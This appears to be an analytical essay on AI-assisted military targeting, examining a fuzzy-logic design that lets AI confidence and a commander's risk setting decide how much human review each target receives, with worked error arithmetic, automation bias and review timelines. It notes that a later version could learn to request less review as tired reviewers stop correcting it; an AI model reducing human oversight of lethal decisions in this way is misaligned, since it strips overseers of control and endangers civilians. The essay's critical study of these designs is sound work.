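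### Letting software choose what people check

Reviewers' time is limited, so it makes sense to spend it on the doubtful cases. A design from the US Army War College, which West Point hosts online, would automate that choice. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, worry that satellites and AI could produce thousands of possible targets in seconds, which would then wait in a queue for analysts. Their controller takes two inputs for each target: the AI's confidence in its detection, and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a knob. It then picks one of three levels of human involvement:

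- *Maximum*: people verify the output of every stage that AI assists, from detection to the choice of weapon and the check for unintended harm.
- *Moderate*: people inspect a stage only if the AI's confidence or its risk assessment misses a strict threshold.
- *Minimum*: AI handles every stage until the last.

At every level, a person makes the final decision to authorize the strike.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. In the worked example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and an AI confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Four combinations therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each combination has a rule that gives 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum, and the controller averages the results. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement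 and one above 0.75 means maximum. If the four rules give 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the target gets moderate review. If the commander then sets the risk tolerance to "high", both of the rules that apply give 0, and the same detection, with the same confidence, goes straight to the final officer.

Having reviewers check only the detections the AI doubts can leave fewer errors, but the benefit depends on how often the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose a cell has 3,000 minutes to review 1,000 detections. The AI is confident about 800, of which 16 are wrong, and doubtful about 200, of which 60 are wrong. If reviewers spend three minutes on each detection and catch 40 percent of the errors, about 46 remain. If they skip the confident 800, spend fifteen minutes on each doubtful one and catch 80 percent of those errors, 28 remain. But in a dust storm, the AI might be confidently wrong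 64 times instead of 16. At the same catch rates, reviewing only the doubtful detections would then leave 76 errors, while reviewing all of them would leave about 74.

That weakness is serious because, as Lowrance and colleagues recognise, a model's confidence is least trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions. The scores come from a function that makes the probabilities of all the model's categories add up to one, even if none of the categories fits. An analyst also can't learn from a vehicle's launcher score whether a family is standing next to it. Randomly checking some of the confident detections would help, and so would Lowrance and colleagues' suggestion that analysts search some images without AI cues.

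The knob is a bigger problem because it combines the risks to different people in one setting. The paper gives the example of a commander whose troops are about to be overrun. That commander has good reason to accept more risk, but the danger to the troops does not make the people in the next village any less likely to be civilians. It would be safer to have a separate setting for civilian risk that the commander could not relax to save time.

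The design may preserve human control or only its last formal step, depending on the level of human involvement chosen and where the system is used. Minimum involvement loses little in an empty valley, but in a city the final officer would be the first person to examine the target and would have to do the work of every skipped stage. Yet the proposal relies on this officer as the "failsafe" that makes skipping those stages acceptable. It would have several officers share the authority to approve, so that approvals do not become the next bottleneck. That would help if it gave each officer more time per target, but an army could also use it to approve more targets.

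They also suggest that a later version could learn how much review to request by tracking whether humans had to correct its past decisions. If tired reviewers stopped correcting mistakes, it would learn to request less review. The design has not been tested.

### What slower review costs

Spending five more minutes reviewing each of 1,000 targets a day takes 83 more hours of work, or about eleven more people on eight-hour shifts. A rich army can afford that, but minutes lost during a battle are harder to make up. If a launcher will drive off in ten minutes and the nearest jet needs four to reach it, the approver has six to decide. An eight-minute check would let the launcher escape, and it might fire at a town that evening. Lowrance and colleagues argue that in a large war an army must strike faster than the enemy can strike it, so caution could get its own soldiers killed.

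Measures against automation bias can also go too far. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's AI law may encourage designs that lead reviewers to overcorrect good advice. In targeting, this would do the same harm as algorithm aversion.

But the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, as Shereshevsky points out, so an army is not bound to prevent every missed target. Armies have often held back because they could not find more targets. He fears that software which finds fifty a day, where people once found a hundred a year, will remove this restraint even if every strike is lawful. He and Yuval Shany suggest, among other options, presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Unlike the limits the Israeli officers described, this threshold would forbid some strikes without authorizing others, though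 an officer could still assume that any strike below it is permitted.

Routine may defeat more safeguards than speed does. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment could become "increasingly procedural". By the two-hundredth target, a commander can acknowledge all four items in the call and response while thinking about something else. Delay alone is no cure, since Becker and colleagues report that making searchers wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare items. Planted targets are the best defence because they can reveal when a procedure has stopped working. Kahn and colleagues give some reason to hope that training also helps. It could include cases where the software is known to be wrong.

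How much of this an army can reasonably demand depends on the time available.

| | Strike planned over days | Target found during a battle | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for review | Often 24 to 96 hours | Usually minutes | Seconds |
| What the approver can do | Study the originals, find a second source and get a separate second opinion | Check live video, consider one reason against, refuse or ask for another look | Little except stop the defence |
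| Main source of control | Examination of this target | Examination, within limits set earlier | Limits set earlier |

The first two columns overlap in practice. Lowrance and colleagues expect many planned targets to move before the strike, so staff must find them again during the battle. The earlier work on the kind of target and the choice of weapon still applies, but somebody has to check again who is nearby.

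For missile defence, Boardman and McNeish accept that real-time supervision may be impossible. A ship's crew can still prepare by looking up the airline routes before switching the system on, deciding in advance what should make it stop, and rehearsing with simulated airliners that the software labels as missiles.
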